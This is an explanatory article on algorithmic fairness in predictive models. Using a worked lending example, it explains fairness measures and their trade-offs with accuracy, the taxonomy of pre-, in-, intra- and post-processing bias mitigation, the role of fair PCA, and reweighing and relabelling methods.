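# Pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing for algorithmic fairness, and the place of dimension reduction among them

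## How bias in a predictive model is measured, and why removing it can cost accuracy

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that deals with predictive models whose decisions or mistakes harm some groups more than others. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a treatment or parole. A model can be accurate on average and still treat some groups unfairly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that maximises overall profit but turns down creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods. Bias can be reduced by changing the data, the training procedure or the finished model's outputs. Judging any of these remedies requires measuring both the bias and the accuracy lost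 by reducing it.

Lending is a useful example because lenders have worked on bias in predictive models the longest. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews, reports that US financial institutions have run fairness programmes for decades. It finds that these programmes share a baseline of anti-discrimination practice that other industries mostly lack, but that firms vary widely in how they test their models.

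A lender that wants to predict repayment starts with records of past applicants. Each record holds *features*, such as income and length of credit history, and a *label*, the outcome to predict, which here is whether the applicant repaid. Training produces a rule that turns a new applicant's features into a *score*. A higher score means repayment is more likely, and the lender accepts applicants who score above a *threshold* it chooses. The *sensitive attribute* is the recorded characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared.

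### How bias gets in

The survey by Pessach and Shmueli (2020) lists several ways a model can become biased. The sample may leave out part of the population. The labels may record biased human decisions or faulty measurements, which the model then learns to reproduce. Training usually minimises total error, which favours the largest group. Some features are *proxies*, which let a model infer the sensitive attribute even when that attribute is not among its inputs.

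Some of these routes matter more than others. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets, trained ordinary models on it and tested them on undamaged data. They measured how often the models correctly identified each group's positive cases. Removing all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data barely changed the difference between the groups in most datasets. The largest increase was in Adult, a standard set of income records, where the difference between men and women rose from 8 to 21 percentage points. Corrupting the labels did more harm. Relabelling a fifth of the women's positive cases as negative also raised the difference to 21 points, and relabelling all of them raised it to 55. The damage was worst in the datasets with strong proxies, presumably because a model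 can learn a bias against a group only if it can distinguish that group from others.

### Why deleting the sensitive column is not enough

Deleting the sensitive attribute before training, known as "fairness through unawareness", fails to remove bias because other columns act as proxies for it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes this as redundant encoding, where the remaining columns together already contain the deleted information. Where people live apart by skin colour, for example, a model that predicts default from postcodes is partly predicting it from skin colour (*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, 2025). *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) lists other examples from the literature, including occupation and working hours as proxies for gender.

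Training a second model to predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining columns shows how much those columns reveal about it. The result is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that this second model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect identification gives 1. Ceccon and colleagues measured 0.93 for gender in the Adult data and 0.79 for age in a German credit dataset. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports at most 0.65 for gender from credit-scoring features. At that level, a model could not reliably identify an individual applicant's gender, but the data could still shift its average decisions for women and men.

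Deleting the proxies too can make predictions worse, because proxies are often good predictors. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the lender Upstart, gives the example of the length of an applicant's credit history, which helps to predict repayment but also indicates age. Lenders typically drop such features and accept the worse predictions. Dropping features one at a time also misses what Sharma calls complex proxies, sets of features that reveal the group only in combination. Group membership itself may also carry useful information, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) counts as another drawback of deletion.

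Correlation can miss a single-feature proxy because it averages over everybody, and a feature may reveal group membership for only a few people. Sharma's test instead finds the range of values in which a group is most concentrated and divides the odds of membership there by the overall odds. If a group makes up 40% of all applicants but 80% of those from one postcode, the odds go from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of 6. A flat rule such as "flag any postcode where 95% belong to one group" would require a factor of 19 for a group that is half the population and about 614 for a group that is 3% of it, so it would miss proxies for small minorities.

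### Three measures and one lender

Suppose a lender knows how 1,000 past applicants turned out. They fall into two groups, and the lender accepts everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Repaid, high score | 270 | 60 |
| Repaid, low score | 90 | 60 |
| Defaulted, high score | 48 | 28 |
| Defaulted, low score | 192 | 252 |
| Base rate (share who repaid) | 60% | 30% |
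| Acceptance rate | 53% | 22% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |

The model is right when a repayer scores high or a defaulter scores low, which happens 774 times, for an accuracy of 77.4%. Accuracy is 77% in group A and 78% in group B, but this similarity doesn't show that the model treats the groups evenly. It is mostly an effect of the base rates. Because 70% of group B defaulted, a model can be right about most of B by giving nearly all of its members low scores.

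The fairness measures look at who gets the loans. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for an applicant whom the lender accepts, $Y=1$ for one who repays, and $G$ for the group. **Demographic parity** asks for equal acceptance rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The lender accepts 318 of the 600 applicants in A (53%) and 88 of the 400 in B (22%), so the demographic parity gap is 31 points. Some auditors prefer the ratio of the two rates, here 0.42, and compare it with the "80 percent rule", under which the lower rate should be at least 0.8 of the higher. Another common cut-off is a gap below 10 points. The lender misses both by a wide margin, but Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, notes that the first is a US employment guideline that credit law does not adopt and the second is only a research convention.

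Hardt and colleagues thought demographic parity was the wrong target. A lender could meet it by choosing carefully in group A and accepting people in B more or less at random. They proposed looking only at those who would repay. **Equal opportunity** requires that such people have the same chance of a loan in each group, which means equal true positive rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

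In A, 270 of 360 repayers get a loan (75%). In B, 60 of 120 do (50%). **Equalized odds** adds the same demand for people who default, so that false positive rates match as well:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The lender accepts 48 of 240 defaulters in group A (20%) and 28 of 280 in group B (10%). Among both repayers and defaulters, applicants from B are therefore less likely than those from A to get a loan.

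These rates are estimates, and they quickly lose precision as groups shrink. Ferrara criticizes audits that report a single number for this reason. Group B's true positive rate is estimated from only 120 people, and a standard 95% interval for the 25-point difference in true positive rates runs from about 15 to 35 points. The difference is real, but a lender that later measured 20 points would have little evidence of improvement.

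### Why equal acceptance costs accuracy

Give the lender a perfect predictor, one that accepts exactly the 480 people who repay. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds without a single error. It does not satisfy demographic parity, because it accepts 60% of A and 30% of B. To bring B up to 60%, the lender has to accept 120 more people there, and the only people left are defaulters. That makes 120 errors, or 12 points of accuracy. Bringing A down to 30% is worse, since it means refusing 180 people who would have repaid. At a common acceptance rate $q$ in between, the number of errors is at least

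$$600\,(0.6-q) + 400\,(q-0.3) = 240 - 200q$$

which is smallest, at 120, when $q$ is 0.6.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved more generally that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's error rate cannot be smaller than the distance between its acceptance rate and its base rate, because every surplus acceptance or refusal is an error. If both groups share one acceptance rate, the two distances must add up to at least the difference in base rates, here 30 points. The total number of errors is lowest when they all fall on the smaller group, where 30% of 400 is 120. If the acceptance rates may differ by 10 points, the minimum falls to 80 errors.

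This floor means that no model with exact demographic parity, whatever method produces it, can exceed 88% accuracy on these records. The floor is less informative about the lender's actual model, which already makes 226 errors. How much accuracy that model would lose to reach parity depends on how well its scores separate repayers from defaulters.

A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds without losing accuracy. Real scores usually predict better for some groups than for others, so a lender that enforces equalized odds has to give up some of its accuracy on the groups the score predicts best. Hardt and colleagues measured the resulting loss of profit using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. They compared the profit under each rule with the largest profit obtainable when the lender may set a separate threshold for each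 racial group. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These percentages are specific to that dataset and break-even point, but equal opportunity can never reduce profit more than equalized odds at the best achievable thresholds, because it is one of the two conditions that make up equalized odds.

### Conflicting criteria and doubtful labels

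It would be convenient to demand everything at once. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show in a few lines why that fails. A group's acceptance rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remaining share times its false positive rate. If the two groups have the same true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), their acceptance rates differ by

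$$(p_A - p_B)\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the base rates. Give group B the rates that A enjoys, 75% and 20%, and its acceptance rate rises to 36.5%, still 16.5 points short of A's. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the model accepts repayers and defaulters equally often, in which case it predicts nothing.

A third family of criteria requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. The lender in the example fails this test too. Of the accepted applicants, 85% in A repaid, against 68% in B, so the lender could argue that it is already lenient towards B. A similar dispute arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer replied that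 defendants with equal scores reoffended at equal rates in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that when base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can meet both standards. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend the conflict to any two of equal acceptance, equal error rates and equal meaning of scores, at least for imperfect scores with predictive value. They also prove that no finite list of such criteria can certify a model as fair, because whenever the groups' data differ, the model fails some criterion outside the list.

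All the accuracy figures so far were calculated as if the labels were correct. *Recovering from Biased Data*, a 2019 paper on labelling bias, models records in which some of one group's positive cases are wrongly labelled negative. Suppose that 240 people in group B really repaid, but the records show half of them as defaulters. The true base rate in B is then 60%, the same as in A, so a perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity. Scored against the records, that predictor appears to make 120 mistakes, and the 12-point loss of accuracy comes entirely from the wrong labels.

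*How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy a false one on these grounds. The benchmark study *ABCFair* (2024) provides some direct evidence for this view, though from only one dataset. It used school-performance data with both biased and unbiased labels, and trained models on the biased ones. Fairer models were less accurate when scored on the biased labels, as usual, but more accurate when scored on the unbiased ones. The methods that had looked best on the usual trade-off did worse on the unbiased labels. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) offers a proof that ideal distributions always exist on which the two goals coincide, but a lender cannot use that proof to determine whether its own records are distorted.

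The choice of measure therefore depends partly on how reliable the labels are. Equal opportunity and equalized odds treat the recorded outcome as the truth about each person, so errors in the record carry over into the measure. Demographic parity does not use outcomes, which Bargh and colleagues consider its practical advantage when trustworthy ones are missing. They regard repayment as a fairly objective label, much more so than a past hiring decision. However, a real lender sees repayment only on the loans it granted, so it has no repayment data for the people it turned away, including any in group B whom it turned away wrongly.

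## The three points of intervention, and where dimension reduction falls

After choosing a measure of bias, a lender must decide where to intervene. It can change the data before it trains a model (*pre-processing*), change the training procedure (*in-processing*), or change the finished model's scores, thresholds or decisions (*post-processing*). The lender in the example could give extra weight to the records of borrowers from B who repaid, add a penalty for the 31-point gap in acceptance rates to the training objective, or accept applicants from B at a lower score.

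### Where the three names come from

The names come from data mining. Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination Prevention Methods*, credit the division to a 2010 paper by Ruggieri and colleagues. They report that data-mining researchers paid little attention to discrimination before 2008, so the classification is nearly as old as the field. Their version also separated direct discrimination, where decision rules mention the group, from indirect discrimination, where the rules use a proxy such as a postcode. The later taxonomies discussed here kept only the stages.

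*Algorithmic Bias* (2016), a tutorial given at the data-mining conference KDD, presented automated decision-making as a chain from data to algorithm to model to decision, with one kind of intervention for each link. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2017) used the tutorial's names for these interventions in a guide for working data scientists. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) cites the guide for the three categories and describes an open-source toolkit built by IBM researchers. It has nine methods: four for pre-processing, two for in-processing and three for post-processing. In the toolkit's code, all nine take in a dataset and return a changed one, so they are easy to swap. Ferrara (2026) still sorts methods into the same three categories.

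The fullest count of this research, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022), covers 341 publications on classifiers for tabular data, with a last search in July 2022. Of these, 212 use in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing. The figures add up to 391 because 44 publications work at two stages and three work at all three stages. Another 23 combine several techniques within one stage, so 70 publications combine methods in total.

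These counts of papers don't show which stage works best or which one firms use. In-processing may lead partly because researchers have to adapt it to each type of model, and each adaptation can become a paper. 24% of the in-processing publications tested their method on more than one type of model, compared with 35% for pre-processing and 43% for post-processing.

### What each stage requires

Bellamy and colleagues tie the choice of stage to access. A team that can modify the training data can pre-process, and a team that can change the learning procedure can use in-processing. A team that can only see the model's inputs and outputs is limited to post-processing, as when a lender buys its scores from an outside supplier. A company that supplies credit records for others to model can only pre-process, since it can alter the data but not the model.

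Access to the sensitive attribute is a separate matter. A lender may have this attribute for past applicants, perhaps because it collected the information for an audit, but be unable or unwilling to use it when deciding on a new application.

| Stage | What the user must be able to change | Sensitive attribute when building the method | Sensitive attribute at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Training data | Yes | No, if only weights or labels change; sometimes, if features change |
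| In-processing | Training code | Yes | Usually not, unless each group has its own model |
| Post-processing | Scores, thresholds or decisions | Usually, to set the adjustment | Usually |

Pre-processing methods differ in whether they need to know a new applicant's group. Reweighing uses group membership only to set the weights of past records, so a model trained on those records can score new applicants without knowing their group. The "disparate impact remover" in the IBM toolkit changes the features, shifting each group's values towards a common distribution while keeping everyone's rank within their group. To adjust a new applicant's income this way, the lender has to know which group to rank it in.

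In-processing usually needs the attribute only during training. In adversarial debiasing, for example, the lender trains a second model to predict the group from the first model's predictions, and trains the first model to make the second less accurate. The lender can discard the second model afterwards. Post-processing tends to need the attribute for longer. To set up the adjustment that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalized odds, the lender needs only the prediction, group and true outcome for each past applicant, but it must then know the group of every new applicant to apply the adjustment.

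A few methods don't need recorded group labels. Hort and colleagues describe one that builds a stand-in variable for the missing labels and another that gives more weight to regions of the data where the model predicts badly. A lender with no group labels could train with such a method, but it couldn't measure the acceptance gap to check whether training had helped.

### Methods that fit two stages, and the one between

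A method can fall into more than one of the three categories. One example comes from a 2010 paper by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy on decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions into end points called leaves and give everyone in a leaf the same decision. Their method changes how the tree chooses its questions during training and relabels some leaves once the tree is complete. Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer cite the paper under in-processing, while *Algorithmic Bias* lists it under both in-processing and post-processing.

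Relabelling the leaves of a decision tree is hard to classify because the meaning of post-processing has narrowed. Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer used the term for modifying the resulting model, whereas Bellamy and colleagues treat the model as a black box and change only its outputs. A method that alters the internals of a trained model is therefore post-processing under the older definition but does not fit the newer one.

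Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) named this missing category *intra-processing* in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*. They had in mind the common practice of taking a large network that someone else trained on general data and adapting it to a particular task. Pre-processing and in-processing would require retraining the whole network, and post-processing would not use the network's *weights*, the internal numbers learned during training. An intra-processing method takes the trained network and a dataset, usually not the original training data, and returns a network with changed or added weights.

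Their simplest version is close to trial and error. It multiplies every weight by a random number near 1, finds the best decision threshold for the altered network, and repeats. It then keeps the network with the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases) among those whose bias is below a limit, such as 0.05. The other versions search for better weights one layer at a time, or retrain the network against a second model that detects bias.

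Savani and colleagues compared these methods with three kinds of post-processing on three standard fairness datasets and a collection of celebrity photographs, and found intra-processing much more effective for networks adjusted in this way. They also found that when they trained the same network from different random starting points, its bias varied far more than its accuracy. A single before-and-after comparison could therefore show an improvement that is mostly due to an unlucky starting network rather than to the method.

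"Intra-processing" has since acquired other meanings. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) uses it for changes to how a language model behaves when it produces text, and puts changes to the model's optimization in a separate category. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for language models, restricts it to changes that need no further training, which excludes the retraining version of Savani and colleagues. Both define pre-processing as changing a model's inputs, a wider category than changing its training data.

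Hort and colleagues treat intra-processing as part of post-processing, and so do Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*. Separating the two is more useful for someone choosing a method, because a lender that buys scores from a supplier can change its thresholds but can't edit the model's weights without access to them.

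A method's category depends on what it changes and whether the predictor has already been trained. Pre-processing alters the data before training begins, and in-processing brings fairness into the training itself. Intra-processing alters the inside of a trained predictor, while post-processing alters only its outputs.

Under this rule, the same technique can occur at different stages. Reweighing is pre-processing when the lender fixes the weights before training. Hort and colleagues found a version that learns the weights during training, which they rightly classify as in-processing.

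The rule also resolves a disagreement about how to classify the method in *Learning Fair Representations*, a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues. The method recodes each person's features into new numbers, called a *representation*, which describe the person as a mixture of a few typical cases. These cases are chosen to hide group membership while keeping other information. *Algorithmic Bias* and *Conscientious Classification* list the method as in-processing, whereas Bellamy and colleagues and Hort and colleagues list it as pre-processing. Both answers are defensible because the method is also trained to predict the outcome, so it produces a predictor along with the recoded data. A lender that uses the built-in predictor is doing in-processing, while one that takes only the recoded data and trains a separate model on them is doing pre-processing.

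### Where a projection belongs

*Dimension reduction* replaces many features with fewer, chosen to keep what matters for some stated purpose. A lender with 50 columns on each applicant might reduce them to five, either to make training easier or to get rid of noise. The most common technique, *principal component analysis* (PCA), is a projection: each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. If $x$ holds an applicant's features, measured from their overall averages, and the columns of the matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one, then the reduced record $z$ and the approximate reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the original are

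$$z = U^\top x, \qquad \hat{x} = Uz$$

PCA chooses the directions in $U$ that make the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ as small as possible on average over all applicants.

Hort and colleagues place dimension reduction under pre-processing, within their large group of representation methods. They cite only four papers there for dimension reduction, and they also list one of these, a 2017 paper by Pérez-Suay and colleagues, under in-processing. Listing it twice is reasonable, because a projection can be applied at any of several points.

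In the simplest case, the lender computes $U$ once from past records, converts all its data and trains a model on the result. The usual label, pre-processing, is correct here. Unlike reweighing, the projection stays in use after training, because every new applicant's features must pass through the same $U$ before the model can score them. The lender needs to know the applicant's group at that point only if it uses a separate projection for each group. Shen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization*, reject separate projections, arguing that they neglect information shared across groups and raise ethical concerns.

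The lender could instead learn the projection and the predictor $f$ together, by minimizing prediction errors plus a penalty for bias:

$$\min_{U,\,f}\; \sum_i \mathrm{loss}\big(f(U^\top x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{bias}(f, U)$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded outcome, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up to reduce bias. This is in-processing. The projection now depends on the outcome the lender wants to predict and the type of predictor, so another team cannot assume it will suit a different model or task.

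Finally, the lender could insert a projection into a network that it has already trained. Suppose the network turns an applicant's features into internal numbers $h$ and computes the score as a weighted sum $w^\top h$. Inserting the projection $P = UU^\top$ just before this last step gives

$$w^\top (Ph) = (Pw)^\top h$$

The right-hand side is the original network with its last weights changed from $w$ to $Pw$. Inserting a projection there is therefore the same as editing the model, so it is intra-processing. If the lender then trains a new last layer on the projected numbers, the projection is pre-processing for that layer.

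A lender can also project a trained model's inputs at decision time without retraining the model, though this is rare. Hort and colleagues call such changes "input correction" and count them as post-processing, but they found only two publications that used it, and both perturbed the data.

### Three roles of dimension reduction

Dimension reduction has three roles in work on fairness. It can be a routine step that itself introduces bias, a way to remove information about group membership, or a way to represent all groups equally well. The role of a projection cannot be inferred from the stage at which it is applied.

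A small example separates them. Suppose the lender has two columns, income and length of credit history, and may keep only one number per applicant. Within each group, income has a variance of 1 and credit history a variance of 1.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The groups have the same average credit history, but the average income in group A is 2 units higher than in group B. With 60% of applicants in A and 40% in B, this difference adds

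$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 2^2 = 0.96$$

to the variance of income across all applicants and brings it to 1.96.

Ordinary PCA keeps the direction with the most variance, so it keeps income, the lender's best proxy for group, and drops credit history, on which the groups look alike. It does this without using group labels. If incomes in each group are normally distributed, income alone identifies the group with an AUC of 0.92. Dropping credit history does not make the group easier to identify, but it does harm by leaving a model trained on the reduced data with only the proxy.

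PCA can also fail one group when the main direction captures more of the variation in the other, as Shen and colleagues illustrate with a dataset. Suppose now that the two groups have the same averages, but income varies more than credit history in group A (variance 4 against 1) and less in group B (1 against 4). Because A is larger, PCA keeps income. This loses a variance of 1 in A and 4 in B, whereas keeping credit history would have lost only 1 in B.

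Shen and colleagues divide the remedies, known as "fair PCA", into two families. *Distribution-equalizing fair PCA* makes the groups look alike after projection. In the example with unequal incomes, it would keep credit history and drop income, although this loses a variance of 1.96 instead of 1.5, along with whatever income adds to the prediction of repayment. If credit history has the same full distribution in both groups, and not just the same average and variance, then so does the reduced number $z$, and any rule that uses only $z$ must accept both groups at the same rate. Equal acceptance rates are demographic parity, so on the lender's 1,000 records the 88% ceiling on accuracy applies to every model trained on a representation that hides the group completely.

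*Error-equalizing fair PCA* instead requires that no group's records be reconstructed much worse than they need to be, so it addresses the example in which PCA followed group A. In the example with unequal incomes, it would keep income, as ordinary PCA does. Dropping credit history loses a variance of 1.5 in each group, and no other single direction would reconstruct either group better. Income therefore meets the criterion perfectly, even though it reveals a record's group in most cases.

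Equalizing reconstruction error between groups does not measure bias in decisions. A lender that skips dimension reduction and keeps every column reconstructs both groups' data without error. It therefore meets the standard perfectly, but the gap in its model's acceptance rates is as wide as before.

Equal reconstruction can still affect decisions indirectly. If ordinary PCA discards the details that distinguish repayers from defaulters in group B, a model will have trouble identifying B's repayers, and their true positive rate will be lower. Restoring those details might raise it. But reconstruction error weighs all variation the same, relevant to repayment or not, so a lender would have to measure the resulting decisions to know whether equal reconstruction helped. Of the three roles, only removing group information acts directly on biased decisions.

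The label "pre-processing" doesn't reflect this difference. At least two of the four dimension-reduction papers that Hort and colleagues cite, those by Samadi and colleagues and by Kamani and colleagues, belong to the error-equalizing family. Both appear in a survey of ways to reduce bias in classifiers, so a lender who wants a smaller acceptance gap could easily pick one of them and get a projection that wasn't designed to provide it.

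## Changing the training data, and why that is attractive

Most pre-processing methods keep every column of the data and change the recorded outcomes, the weight given to each record, or the values in the columns. Much of their appeal is that whoever holds the data can apply them before anyone has chosen a model. Whether they remove bias from the decisions depends on the data the model receives about new applicants, which many of these methods leave unchanged.

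### Relabelling near the decision boundary

The most direct method changes the outcome labels in the training data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call it "massaging". The data holder first trains an ordinary model to rank people by how likely a positive outcome is. The data holder then changes negative labels to positive in the disadvantaged group, starting with the highest-ranked people, and changes an equal number of positive labels to negative in the other group, starting with the lowest-ranked. This keeps the total number of positive labels the same. The model's predictions are least certain for the people whose labels change, so the loss of accuracy should be small.

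The number of pairs to relabel is the difference in base rates times the product of the group sizes, divided by the total. For the lender this is

$$M = \frac{0.3 \times 600 \times 400}{1000} = 72$$

The lender relabels 72 defaulters in group B as repayers and 72 repayers in group A as defaulters, so that both groups have a recorded repayment rate of 48%. If the lender uses its existing scores to choose whom to relabel, the 72 from B are the 28 defaulters with high scores and the 44 just below the threshold. The 72 from A all come from the 90 repayers with low scores.

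If the original records were correct, the relabelled data contain 144 false outcomes, and a model that reproduced the new labels perfectly would have a real accuracy of 85.6%. This is lower than the 88% maximum for demographic parity because relabelling also keeps the number of acceptances at 480. Kamiran and Calders proved that under this condition, a perfect predictor loses 0.48 points of accuracy for each point by which it reduces the lender's gap, compared with 0.4 points if the number of acceptances can change.

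Relabelling seems better suited to records that are already biased, but it may not make them more accurate. Suppose again that 240 people in B repaid but the records show 120 of them as defaulters. Even if all 72 changes in B correct real mistakes, 48 mistakes remain there and the lender has added 72 new ones in A, so 120 labels are still wrong. Relabelling only B's records would avoid the new mistakes, but the lender would have to know that B's labels were the wrong ones.

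### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in training. The weight depends on the person's group and outcome:

$$w(\text{group}, \text{label}) = \frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group}, \text{label})}$$

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Repayers from B would make up 0.4 × 0.48 = 19.2% of the lender's records but make up only 12%, so each gets a weight of 19.2/12 = 1.6.

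| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 360 | 0.8 | 288 |
| A, defaulted | 240 | 1.3 | 312 |
| B, repaid | 120 | 1.6 | 192 |
| B, defaulted | 280 | 0.743 | 208 |

The weighted repayment rate is 48% in both groups. During training, the algorithm multiplies the error on each record by its weight, so misjudging a repayer from B adds twice as much to the total error as misjudging a repayer from A.

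If a training algorithm cannot use weights, resampling can achieve the same balance by copying some records and dropping others. The lender would remove 72 repayers from A and 72 defaulters from B, and add 72 copies of defaulters in A and 72 copies of repayers in B. *Uniform sampling* picks these records at random. *Preferential sampling* picks the ones nearest the decision boundary, for example by dropping the defaulters in B with the highest scores. Other methods create synthetic records that resemble existing ones instead of copying them.

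Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on the Adult income records, changing only the training data and measuring the results on untouched test data. A model that classifies people by their seven most similar neighbours had a demographic parity gap of 17.93 points between men and women. Preferential sampling cut it to 0.11 points, although the model could not use sex when making predictions. For a decision tree that could use sex, the gap fell from 16.48 to 3.32 points, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Deleting the sex column alone left the tree's gap at 16.65 points. Relabelling and preferential sampling gave better trade-offs than reweighing and uniform sampling, presumably because they concentrate their changes where the model's decisions are most likely to flip.

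None of the methods guarantees these results, because new applicants' features stay the same. Suppose the lender's model can see only the example's high or low score. In the original records, 81% of people with high scores and 25% of those with low scores repaid. After reweighing, these figures are 79% and 28%. The model still accepts everyone with a high score and refuses everyone else, so the acceptance rates stay at 53% and 22%. Relabelling also leaves these rates unchanged.

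Reweighing helps when a model uses features as stand-ins for group membership. In the weighted data, group membership no longer predicts repayment, so a postcode that predicted repayment only because it revealed the group no longer helps the model. A feature that predicts repayment within each group still helps, and if the groups differ on that feature, their acceptance rates will probably differ too.

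Better weights than the formula's may exist. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the most successful sets of weights. They compared the evolved weights with the formula's weights and with equal weights on 11 datasets, using random forests, which average many decision trees. They allowed each method 1,000 models on each of 20 random splits of the data, and scored it by the range and quality of the trade-offs its models offered between a measure of accuracy and a measure of fairness.

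Evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets when the two measures were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when a measure of differences in false negatives replaced demographic parity. The formula's weights did not differ significantly from equal weights overall. The scoring method probably explains part of this poor result for ordinary reweighing. The formula produces a single set of weights, so its 1,000 models differ only in their random starting points and can't offer a wide range of trade-offs, whereas the genetic algorithm tries a new set of weights for nearly every model.

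Saini and colleagues also give a toy example of how a model can improve its parity score by treating people worse. There are two people in one group and four in the other. The model at first accepts nobody from the small group and three people from the large one. After reweighing, it still accepts nobody from the small group and only one person from the large one, so the gap in acceptance rates falls from 75 to 25 percentage points. Accuracy is still four out of six.

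### FairBalance: weights aimed at equalized odds

Reweighing gives every group the overall base rate. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, gave every group a weighted base rate of 50% instead, in order to bring models closer to equalized odds. Their weight is the size of the person's group divided by the number of people in that group with the same outcome:

$$w(\text{group}, \text{label}) = \frac{n_{\text{group}}}{n_{\text{group},\,\text{label}}}$$

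Halving the lender's weights so that they add up to 1,000 gives 0.83 for repayers and 1.25 for defaulters in group A, and 1.67 and 0.71 in group B. These weights are close to the reweighing weights only because the lender's overall base rate, 48%, happens to be close to 50%.

The reason for choosing 50% comes from how logistic regression works. This common model gives each person $i$ a predicted probability of repayment $f_i$, and training ends when the weighted errors cancel out. If they cancel out within each group, then

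$$w_1 \sum_{i\ \text{repaid}} (1 - f_i) = w_0 \sum_{i\ \text{defaulted}} f_i$$

where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are that group's weights for repayers and defaulters. FairBalance gives a group's repayers and defaulters the same total weight. The equation then reduces to a simple condition: the average score of the group's repayers plus the average score of its defaulters equals 1. Since this sum is the same for every group, no group has higher scores on both counts.

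Equalized odds is more demanding. If repayers average 0.8 and defaulters 0.2 in group A, while repayers average 0.6 and defaulters 0.4 in group B, the two averages sum to 1 in each group, but B's repayers are much worse off. The argument also applies only to average scores on the training data, whereas new applicants get a yes or a no. Errors are sure to cancel out within each group only if the model can adjust its scores group by group. It can do this if, for instance, group membership is one of its inputs, as it was in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

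Those experiments used logistic regression on eight datasets, with 30 random splits of each. Yu and colleagues measured the difference in scores between groups, first among people with positive outcomes and then among people with negative outcomes, and averaged the two. FairBalance did best or tied for best on this measure in every dataset. In the Adult data, the average difference fell from 0.14 to 0.02, while accuracy fell from 85% to 81%.

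The results for 30,000 credit card clients in a dataset on payment defaults are less encouraging. FairBalance cut the difference in scores from 0.08 to 0.01, but it also lowered accuracy from 81% to 69% and made the decisions less fair, raising the largest difference in true positive rates between any two groups from 4 to 17 points. Ordinary reweighing kept accuracy at 81% and cut the difference in true positive rates to 1 point. Both methods barely changed how well the model ranked good clients above bad ones, so FairBalance probably lost accuracy because the threshold stayed at 0.5 after the weights had shifted everyone's scores. A lender that uses these weights should therefore choose a new threshold.

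### Repairing the features

A data holder can also change the features so that they reveal less about the group. The best-known method, the disparate impact remover, comes from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) by Feldman and colleagues. It replaces each person's value with the value that someone of the same rank would have in a common distribution. If $F_g$ gives the rank of a value within group $g$, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and $F_*^{-1}$ turns a rank into a value in the common distribution, the repaired value is

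$$\bar{x} = F_*^{-1}(F_g(x))$$

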